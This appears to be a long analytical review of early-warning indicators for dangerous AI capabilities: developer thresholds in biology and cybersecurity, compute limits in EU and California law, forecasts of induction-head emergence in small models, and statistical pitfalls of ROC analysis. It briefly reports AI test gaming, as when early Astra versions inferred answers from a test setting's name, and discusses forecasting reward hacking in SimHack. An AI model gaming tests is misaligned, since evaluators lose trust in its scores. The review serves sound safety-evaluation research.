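One of OpenAI's biology tests has the opposite problem. The table gives Astra's results on the four tests for the High level. When a model refuses dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates the score it would have if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Trigger level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
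|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and Astra as High, but all five scored below 54% on the test of published protocols. At that threshold, the test had a true positive rate of zero for the High designation. By contrast, every model in OpenAI's July 2025 comparison beat the average expert on an earlier version of the virology test, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not treated as High.

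The result in the third row depends on how refusals are counted. Astra scores well below the trigger level if they count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes to avoid underestimating a model that knows the answer but declines to give it. This is cautious, but it allows safety training to raise the indicator. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some scores to safety training rather than greater ability. Testing a version of Astra trained to answer everything would give a cleaner measurement.

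### Combining tests in cybersecurity

OpenAI used three tests for the High level in cybersecurity, each linked to a skill that past attacks had required. The first was a set of professional hacking competitions. The second, CVE-Bench, required a model to find and exploit known types of flaws in web applications, and measured how consistently it succeeded. The third, Cyber Range, required complete attacks on a simulated network. A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High, but passing did not prove that it was, because the tests had no active defenders and the simulated network was tidier than a real one.

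Requiring warnings from several tests reduces false warnings but increases misses. Suppose each of three tests gives a warning for 90% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. All three would give a warning for 73% of dangerous models (0.9³) and 6% of safe ones (0.4³). In practice, tests of related skills are often wrong about the same models, so both effects would be smaller.

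GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. The two models performed equally well in the hacking competitions. OpenAI may have seen a clearer difference in the simulated attacks or in evidence it did not publish, but the CVE-Bench scores alone do not justify treating the two models differently.

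These tests were not in use for long. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, solved 96.7% of a newer, harder set of competition tasks, and OpenAI retired both that set and CVE-Bench when it tested Astra. An earlier revision of the competition tasks, in July 2025, had lowered models' scores by roughly 30% to 50%. OpenAI reran o3 and o4-mini on the revised tasks to compare them with ChatGPT agent. Testing these indicators over several years would require rerunning older models in this way every time the tests change.

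The evidence against Critical capability in GPT-5.6 came from a more open-ended test, in which the model searched for flaws in widely used software for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but never built a complete attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol's main weakness was judging which flaws deserved more work. Eight weeks later, the company designated Astra as Critical. A test with no successes can show that a model is below a threshold, but is little help in estimating how far below it is.

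### Training compute as a warning

A common approximation for the computation used to train a language model is:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

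Checking these compute limits against the table requires each model's training compute, which companies seldom publish. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave partial information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published in December 2026. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

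California's 10^26 line may have missed some designated models. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 classifiers, which block harmful chemical and biological requests, to all its recent frontier models. If those include the models Kaplan describes, some models below that line had safeguards against sharing dangerous biological knowledge. The true positive rate can't be calculated without a compute figure for each model.

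The European compute limit probably has the opposite weakness. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above 10^25. If most later flagship models also exceeded the limit, it gives a warning for them whether or not their developers applied a safety designation. But outside estimates can be wrong, and Kaplan wrote in the same post that those for Claude models had typically been too high.

As training methods improve, developers can also train equally dangerous models with compute further and further below a fixed limit. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations will need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. By contrast, more and more models will pass a fixed threshold on a capability test.

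Even exact compute figures would not reflect changes made after training. SecureBio found ChatGPT agent roughly equal to o3 on tasks that did not benefit much from searching many sources, and better on those that did, so the agent's tools contributed to its designation. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clearer case. They have identical weights, so training compute could not distinguish the version with extra safeguards from the one without them.

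Defenders of compute limits reply that the limits are meant to select models for scrutiny, not to predict danger. The laws support this reading. European law requires the developer of a model above its limit to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not ban the model. The developer can argue that the model does not belong in the stricter category, and regulators can add models that fall below the limit. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A company comes under the law by training a single model above 10^26 operations, so it keeps some of its duties even if its next model is smaller.

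Like Anthropic's slope ratio, a compute limit is a first screen, so false warnings matter less if the next stage of checking is a small burden compared with a catastrophe. Misses still matter, because a model that the screen leaves out may never be examined closely. The European limit could be a useful filter even if it flags almost every leading model. The California limit needs more support from other rules, because some of the state's requirements, such as publishing a report before release, apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

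### Indicators as aids to judgement

No simple automatic rule would have reproduced OpenAI's decisions in biology. If a model had to pass all four tests, none of the models in the table would have been rated High, because none passed the test on published protocols. If one pass had been enough, GPT-4o would have been rated High for its virology result, long before ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's advisers could also consider outside experts' reports and the total change over several models.

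People can also notice when a score is wrong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by using a different one from its training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. In a biology test, some early versions of Astra worked out how many of the candidate proteins were correct from the name of a setting on the test computer. An automatic trigger would have counted any points gained this way. Errors can also lower scores. During SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, the product began answering after about 15 seconds instead of searching at length, and it scored below o3.

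But judgement also makes it easier for a company to explain away a warning. A developer that wants to release a model can question a test after seeing an inconvenient score, replace it or demand stronger evidence. Anthropic's conclusion about its three speedups may be correct, but outsiders could not have known in advance what result would have changed the company's mind. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all.

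OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex combines the two approaches. Passing all three tests did not prove that the model was dangerous, but OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule the danger out. This protects against a missed warning better than waiting for certainty would, but OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems.

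A company could make this approach easier to check by publishing each trigger level before testing begins, explaining any decision to override a warning, and running old and new tests side by side before retiring the old ones. Outside researchers could then score both the indicators and the company's decisions to override them.

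## Forecasting when an ability appears in small trained models

Small models take little enough compute that a researcher can train dozens with the same settings, record when each one gains an ability, and see how often a warning would have been right. Nobody can train a frontier model that many times. The researcher can also build small models in which the ability can't appear, which supply the negative cases that frontier records lack.

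*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, comes closest to a full test of this kind. Howe trained 118 small language models on one graphics card and also analysed 466 runs from earlier work. The language models were learning induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern.

### Induction and the head that forms before it

If a text contains the pair "A B" and later another "A", a model that has learned induction predicts "B", even if the pair is random. Language models are transformers, which read text as tokens and use attention heads to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Induction needs two kinds of head in different layers:

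- A previous-token head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "B" now carries the information that it followed "A".
- An induction head in the second layer looks back from the new "A" to the token that followed the earlier "A", and raises that token's probability.

The induction head can't work without the previous-token head, so the appearance of a previous-token head might warn that induction is coming.

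*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form within a short window of training that does not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. The same researchers built the previous-token step into the architecture of some models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' inner workings, one-layer models then learned from context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models started doing so earlier. This is good evidence that the previous-token head helps cause induction rather than merely preceding it.

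Part of the timing is predictable before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula for the number of weight updates before induction heads form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should form after about 2,800 updates. The predictions, converted to tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed results, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't answer Howe's question of which of thirty such runs would learn induction first.

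### Thirty runs with the ability and fifteen without

The 30 runs, which differed only in random seed, trained two-layer transformers on an invented language in which some passages repeat. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten of these were trained on the same language without the repetition, so copying never helped them, and five had only one layer, too few to form an induction head.

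Howe measured how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats, and counted the model as having gained the ability once this advantage reached 2 nats at two checks in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means the model gave the correct token about 7.4 times (e²) as much probability when the sequence repeated. An earlier definition had set the threshold at half of the highest value in the run, but it failed when one public model produced an extreme value late in training.

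The indicator was a score for how strongly a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, with a trigger level of 0.10. All 30 models passed that level before they gained induction, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400 (a step is one update of the weights). The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before induction appeared. In the ten runs without repetition, the score never rose above 0.061. The score was therefore higher for the model that gained induction in all 300 pairings with these runs, which gives an AUC of 1. The one-layer models produced no warnings either.

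The indicator also predicted the order in which the 30 models would gain the ability. The rank correlation between warning time and event time was 0.977, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, and the other 15 all gained induction within it. Without the indicator, always predicting the middle of the range, step 6,525, could have been wrong by as much as 875 steps. With it, predicting the middle of the forecast interval was wrong by at most 150 steps. The indicator improved the forecast, but the runs did not differ much to begin with. The last run to gain induction did so at a step only 1.31 times that of the first, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance for the test to be worthwhile.

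### Ranking skill and lead time

A much simpler rule ranked the runs equally well, also with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a warning when the training loss, the model's average prediction error, fell below 2.077. Howe chose that level with hindsight to give the rule its best chance. Even so, the median lead time was only 50 steps, and one warning came 25 steps too late. The loss drops sharply when a model starts to copy, so the rule detects the change while it is happening.

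Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally useful. Howe reported that plan as a mistake and now requires both figures for every rule.

A signal can also appear long before an ability does without helping to predict which run will gain the ability first. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later. Memorization came first in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than that of any internal signal in the study. But every run of a given task reached memorization at the same checkpoint, so its timing could not be used to predict which run would grok first. The internal signal was barely better at this, with a rank correlation of 0.18, and Sivasankar withdrew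 an earlier claim that it predicted the change.

### Frozen rules and blind tests

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study a finished model, identify a signal, and then look for it in copies saved earlier in training. This method can find a signal that fits past runs by luck.

Howe guarded against this by fixing and publishing the trigger level and the forecast interval before training new models, on which each rule could be scored only once. The first test used a wider model and less repetition, and the forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs, where seven were needed to pass. The second test used a different invented language, and the forecast was right in 9 of 10 runs. Each test also included three runs in which induction could not appear, and none of them produced a warning.

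Across the whole project, the final version of the indicator gave no false warnings in 33 negative runs. But an indicator with a true false positive rate of 8.7% would still give no false warnings in 33 independent negative runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 such runs without a false warning.

Having few negative runs also affects how an analyst chooses a trigger level. Howe allowed a false positive rate of at most 5%. After one unreliable result based on a single negative run, Howe also required at least five negative runs in both the training and test sets of every split. With only five, one false warning is a 20% false positive rate, so the 5% cap allows none.

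### A language built to fool the rule

Howe expected the previous-token head to form even in the runs without repetition and cause false warnings. The head did not form, because a model can predict the next token in those runs from the current token alone. The runs were therefore too easy a test for false warnings.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, whether or not anything repeats. A previous-token head therefore improves a model's predictions even without induction. In ten runs where induction could not appear, the head formed anyway, and the original rule gave a false warning in all ten. The same problem could arise with frontier models, since a model may learn the chemistry needed for a weapon because chemistry helps with harmless tasks.

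The revised indicator gives a warning only when a previous-token head and partial success at copying are both present at the same check. Partial copying alone gave temporary false warnings in two of ten runs, and it did not predict timing in the original 30 runs (rank correlation −0.03). The combined signal gave no false warnings in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that learned induction, the order in which the signal appeared matched the order in which induction appeared, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

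Requiring two signs usually causes more misses, but this test had none. Howe specified the combination before running the test, so the rule was not fitted to the failure. Still, Howe could choose the second sign well only because researchers already knew how induction works.

### A warning at 84% of the time to the event

The fixed lead of about 975 steps between warning and event had held in two blind tests, but it did not hold when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, made the lead 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of sequences per update made it 2.35 times as long.

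What stayed roughly constant was the warning's position as a share of the time to the event. Across 80 runs, the warning came at a median of 84.3% of that time, and always between 73.9% and 89.8%. The event therefore comes at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. The table compares this rule with the fixed lead:

| Step of the warning | Event forecast with a fixed lead of 975 steps | Event forecast at 1.19 times the warning |
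|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3,475 | 2,975 |
| 5,500 | 6,475 | 6,545 |
| 10,000 | 10,975 | 11,900 |

The two rules give nearly the same result in the middle row, which is close to the typical run in Howe's first experiment. The early blind tests did not change the speed of learning much, so their results could not distinguish between the rules.

If the same fraction held for a large model, the time a developer had to prepare would depend on how far into training the ability appeared. The developer would have about eight days' notice of an ability that appeared on day 50. If better methods brought it forward to day 10, the notice would shrink to a day and a half, but securing a data centre would take just as long.

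Howe found the 84% figure after looking at the results, so a third blind test checked it at a new learning rate. The predicted interval was 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning, and all five runs gained induction within it. This test was easier than the first two because the interval was wide. For a warning at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is more than four times as wide as the fixed rule's interval and covers about three-quarters of the range in the original 30 runs. The five actual multiples were between 1.16 and 1.23, so a much narrower interval would also have contained them.

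Nobody has explained why the figure should be 84%, and other signals behave differently. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tracked how much the result of two weight updates depends on their order. On a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the lead time fitted this formula, where t is the step at which the network groks:

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18

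In a run that groks at 1,700 steps, the lead is about 57% of the time to grokking, and the share grows in slower runs. The formula can't hold for very slow runs, because when grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than all the training before grokking. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

### Indicators that failed when training changed

The 466 earlier runs covered grokking in two settings, arithmetic with remainders and recognizing handwritten digits. Some runs used altered training methods that changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100. Howe describes some of these methods in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026). One encouraged the network to represent a + b and b + a the same way, which made grokking come 2.7 times sooner, or 17 times sooner when Howe also limited the size of the weights.

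In ordinary runs on handwritten digits, an indicator that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning before grokking, about 60% of the delay. It gave no false warnings in runs that had learned the wrong structure. One of its signals was the overall size of the weights. Ordinary networks grok only when their weights are within a certain range, so the indicator could avoid false warnings by issuing warnings only within that range.

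The altered methods kept the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never grok, but the networks grokked anyway. In these networks, an indicator based on weight size alone had a median lead of zero. The combined indicator also failed, because the signals that had prevented false warnings now blocked correct ones.

A simpler indicator, which measured how far the task's structure had formed inside the network, still had a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the altered methods. But it tended to give false warnings when negative runs resembled positive ones. In the arithmetic runs, no indicator could meet the 5% cap, because blocked networks showed more apparent progress than networks that later grokked.

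Howe got the best compromise by combining the simpler indicator with a range of acceptable weight sizes taken from earlier theory rather than fitted to the ordinary runs. This combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the altered methods and missed no cases. Trigger levels fitted in one setting never worked in the other.

Another indicator measured structure without using the correct answers and had a lead of 34,200 steps, but it gave false warnings in new runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the altered training method. Runs trained that way tended to grok, so detecting the method had been enough to score well.

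### High scores for weak warnings

Other recent studies show why lead time and AUC need the checks that Howe applied. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured how badly a simple linear model describes the recent changes in a network's answers, and gave a warning when this error rose far above its baseline. On five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, they report an AUC of about 0.93. The warnings themselves were much less accurate:

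| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading at 5 times the baseline | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1,774 steps |
| Two readings in a row at 10 times the baseline (chosen rule) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1,068 steps |
| One reading at 20 times the baseline | 0.40 | 0.25 | Not given |

The chosen rule warned of four real cases and gave six false warnings. These figures don't fit the AUC of 0.93 either. A curve through the points for the two single-reading rules can be no higher than 0.4 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and no higher than 1 over the rest, so its AUC is at most 0.85. The 0.93 must therefore have been calculated from a different score, perhaps one that ignores whether the warning came in time. On another set of seeds, the chosen rule gave almost no warnings.

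*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found that before a model learned a hard task, its internal representations always collapsed to a few dimensions and then recovered. But the models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, so there were almost no failures to compare against, and the collapse occurred early in training in every task. In a larger public model with 410 million parameters, the representations collapsed and recovered on a logic task, but accuracy never rose above 28% and later fell to 4%.

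A lead time can also depend on hindsight. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps before grokking, counted from when its forecast error first fell below 20%. Someone watching the run could not have known that error until the network had grokked.

### Forecasts made before training

A forecast made before training starts gives a developer the most notice and a chance to change the plan. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), researchers gave small models extra training on a task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate when the ability would appear without it in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the small ones.

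In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast reward hacking, a dangerous tendency to earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. The starting rate of hacking alone was a poor indicator of onset, because models that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner.

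Deng and colleagues' simulator learned from ten runs of a small model how each kind of behaviour spreads during training. It predicted the onset of hacking for a model about seven times as large under eight training plans it had not seen. The median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan, and the rank correlation was 0.85. They also used the simulator to choose an order of training problems that nearly doubled the time before hacking took over. But the predictions covered only the same pool of problems, so they would not have revealed a new kind of loophole.

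### Small models and known mechanisms

Howe's language-model forecasts cover one ability in tiny models trained on invented languages. In seven public sets of larger saved models from three families, the largest with about a billion parameters, the previous-token head always formed before induction. This supports the order of events but not the forecast of when they happen.

The method also requires knowing the mechanism behind an ability. Researchers have traced how two attention heads produce induction, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes able to plan a cyberattack. Without that account, an analyst would not know which internal signal to watch or how to build a convincing trap.

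Howe worked alone, choosing the definitions, training the models and scoring the results. The advance predictions are time-stamped, but they are in Howe's own public repository rather than an independent registry. Howe reports many failed predictions, including two tests in which the main rule failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. The data and code are public, so other researchers could easily repeat the work.

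They could also use negative cases that occurred by chance, as they might in a real model, rather than ones made by removing a layer. Howe dismissed public models as a test of timing because each set of training settings had only one run. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten runs at each of five sizes in Pythia, one of the families Howe used. The same ability appeared at very different times in models of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned a repetition task. The saved copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which is too far apart for studying induction in Pythia but might be close enough for abilities that appear later.

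## Where the assumptions of ROC analysis fail for AI

Howe could measure false warnings because some of the small models never gained the ability. The record of frontier AI has few such cases, and it also violates several other assumptions of ROC analysis. Sometimes this makes the AUC impossible to calculate, but more often it makes the AUC misleadingly high.

### When every system crosses

If a developer counts as a positive case when its models eventually cross the threshold, and every developer's models do, there are no negative cases. The false positive rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

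A forecast window seems to provide the safe cases that ROC analysis needs, because it counts the early part of each record as safe. Suppose a developer's score starts at 20, rises by one point a month and crosses the threshold of 56 at month 36. If the 12 months before the crossing count as dangerous, months 0 to 23 are safe and months 24 to 35 are dangerous, which gives 24 × 12 = 288 pairs of one safe month and one dangerous month.

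| Indicator | Value in safe months | Value in dangerous months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 to 43 | 44 to 55 | 1 |
| Change since month 0 | 0 to 23 | 24 to 35 | 1 |
| Calendar month | 0 to 23 | 24 to 35 | 1 |
| Growth rate | 1 point a month | 1 point a month | 0.5 |

The perfect AUCs show only that the dangerous months came last. The growth rate has an AUC of 0.5 because it is the same every month, which makes every pair a tie, but a forecaster needs it to estimate the crossing date. A developer with a score of 44 is 12 points from the threshold, which is 12 months away at a growth rate of one point a month.

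Subtracting a fixed baseline from the scores doesn't change their ranking, so it can't change the AUC within one rising series. A moving baseline can, because it subtracts a different amount each month.

Fixed baselines start to matter when an analyst pools several series. In both of the following examples, scores grow by one point a month. In the first, one company's biology score rises from 20 to its threshold of 56, while its cybersecurity score rises from 60 to its threshold of 96. In the second, two developers share a threshold of 100, but one starts at 64 and crosses it at month 36, while the other starts at 40 and crosses it at month 60.

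| Pooled series | AUC of the raw score | AUC of the change since month 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two domains with different thresholds | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two developers with the same threshold | 1 | 0.875 |

The baseline helps in the first example because it removes a difference in scale, but it hurts in the second because it removes a real head start. Salmon populations are more like the first example because they differ in natural size, whereas developers measured on a single index are more like the second. An early baseline that worked well for salmon may therefore do worse for AI than a plain score.

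One remedy is to compare developers on the same date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. If three of them crossed a threshold in the year after a chosen date and nine did not, the analyst could form 27 pairs of one that crossed and one that did not, and the calendar would score 0.5, no better than chance. But this only tests whether an indicator can identify which developer will cross first, which is easier than predicting when it will cross, because the leader in January will usually still lead in June. Comparing domains within one company has the same limit, and also requires a common scale for abilities as different as biology and hacking.

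### Cases chosen for their outcome

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how analysts can go wrong when they start from dramatic past events and look for the signs that came before them. The fallacy gets its name from cases like one in which the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction in 1968. An expert had testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. That didn't make the defendant's innocence equally unlikely, because several people in a big city might match.

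Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. Conditions never got worse, but in 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. They then checked the data from just before each collapse for two popular warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation. Both were more common before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

At the time of the forecast, each population was still likely to recover, so its later collapse doesn't make these signs successful predictions. A population that crosses the critical size by chance has to fall quickly, and the start of the fall shows up as rising variance. The ecologist Drake had suggested using this pattern to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same pattern appears during any large swing,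 even in systems that have only one stable state and so can't tip into another.

Someone who collects sudden jumps in AI ability will have the same problem. Many of the jumps will follow a few unusually good test results, partly because those results were the beginnings of the jumps. The collection will leave out the occasions when equally good results were not followed by a jump.

The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every major release from a fixed list of developers between two dates. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) compares honey bee colonies that survived with colonies that collapsed, and finds that the warning signs did not separate them well enough for beekeepers to act on. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with many repeated runs also avoid the error. Howe's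 small models are the closest equivalent in AI.

### Cases that are not independent

Even with perfectly independent cases, an AI test would be very imprecise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC of *A* from *D* dangerous and *S* safe cases:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × S)}

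Q₁ is the chance that two random dangerous cases both outrank a random safe one, and Q₂ is the chance that a random dangerous case outranks two random safe ones. Under a convenient assumption about the distribution of the scores, Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

With five dangerous cases, five safe cases and an AUC of 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The standard error is √(0.551 / 25), or about 0.15. The usual 95% interval would run from 0.51 to 1.09, even though an AUC can't exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact, asymmetric interval when so few pairs are out of order. Either way, the data would fit both a nearly perfect indicator and one barely better than chance.

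Comparing two indicators takes far more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an analyst needs 158 dangerous and 158 safe cases for each indicator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an AUC of 0.70 and one of 0.80. Scoring both indicators on the same cases would reduce that number, but developers' biology and cybersecurity designations have so far supplied only four useful first crossings.

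The formula also assumes that each case is new evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review of medical AI, warns that the formula can understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from the same patient. Successive models from one developer are similar, because they share methods, data and staff. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

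effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here *N* is the number of observations, *m* is the average number per group, and *c* is the correlation within a group. *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing* (2026) used 231 measurements from 29 patients. With a correlation of 0.262, these were equivalent to about 82 independent measurements.

For AI the loss could be much greater. Thirty models from three developers, with a correlation of 0.5 within each developer, would provide about as much information as 5.5 independent cases. More models from the same three developers would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent cases cannot exceed 3 / 0.5 = 6.

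Even that is optimistic if the developers also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Strong models from different companies therefore tend to make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strong correlations among the errors of 15 small models, and these were not clearly stronger between models from the same family.

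Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes, and the errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, three forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation may come from questions whose answers were in the training data. These studies also compare models' answers rather than the dates when models crossed thresholds, so they are only indirect evidence about the cases in an ROC test.

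Analysts can correct part of the error by resampling whole groups. An ordinary bootstrap repeatedly resamples individual observations and recalculates the AUC, and the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups instead, such as all the models from one developer. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated 100 animals with six blood tests each. When results from the same animal were clearly correlated, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC only 55% to 82% of the time. The cluster bootstrap raised this to about 94%.

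A resampling method that works with 100 animals may not work with three developers. Drawing three developers with replacement gives only ten different samples, and some of those might contain no dangerous cases.

### A trend that changes speed

A trigger level chosen on past cases stays useful only if the indicator's relation to the outcome stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 100 points and scores have been rising by 8 points a year, so an analyst sets a trigger level of 92 to get a year's notice. If growth doubles to 16 points a year, the same trigger level gives six months' notice. Growth in METR's time horizons seems to have sped up in this way in 2024. The AUC from the older record would not reveal the problem, because a score closer to the threshold would still rank as more dangerous.

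*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) points out that calculating a statistic such as variance over a moving window assumes the system is not changing within that window, even though the purpose is to find out whether it is changing. A longer window gives a more precise estimate but mixes more of the old conditions with the new. A rapid or irregular change may also leave no gradual trend to detect. The training methods behind reasoning models may have been such a change for AI.

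Setting the trigger level in units of time partly solves the problem. The analyst divides the distance to the threshold by the recent growth rate and gives a warning when the result falls to twelve months. At 16 points a year, that happens at a score of 84. However, errors in the growth rate now affect the timing. If the analyst measures growth as 12 points a year when it is really 16, the warning comes at a score of 88, only nine months ahead.

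Analysts can also calculate separate AUCs for the years before and after a known change. This shows whether an indicator worked in both periods, but it splits an already small sample.

### Thresholds that move

ROC analysis assumes that crossing a threshold means the same thing throughout the record, but developers keep revising their definitions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, in September 2023, and 11 others have since done so. A twelve-month warning window that opened in late 2025, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, would close under version 3.4 or later. Not every revision changes a threshold, but Anthropic's July definition of its AI research threshold was easier to meet than its April definition.

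In a small test, relabeling a few cases can change the AUC substantially. The eight invented cases used earlier to explain ROC curves had scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3 for the dangerous systems and 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the safe ones, giving an AUC of 0.75. Suppose a revised threshold makes the system with a score of 8 dangerous and the one with a score of 3 safe. The indicator and its scores are unchanged, but every dangerous system now scores higher than every safe one, so the AUC rises to 1.

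The analyst should first score each warning against the threshold definition in force when the forecaster issued it, since the forecaster could not have known about a later one. Repeating the test with one definition for every case would show how much changes in the definition affect the results. This second test requires enough detail about old models to judge them by a new definition. Outsiders seldom have that detail, and they are even less likely to be able to apply one company's definition to another company's models.

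### Outcomes that are not yet known

Many AI warnings are too recent to score. Suppose a company issues ten warnings with twelve-month windows, and three come true within six months. None can prove false until the year is over, so an analyst who counts only the settled warnings at six months will report that all three were correct. If two more come true by the end of the year, the final figure will be five out of ten.

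Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study or are still healthy when it ends. They call these records censored. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, review methods that calculate a separate ROC curve for each point in time, so a case can be safe on the twelve-month curve and dangerous on the twenty-four-month one. The researcher must also decide which cases to compare. Take four invented developers, with indicator scores from month 0:

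| Developer | Indicator score | Month of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 12 |
| R | 7 | 20 |
| S | 3 | None by month 24 |

At twelve months, the three standard definitions give three different results:

| Definition | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
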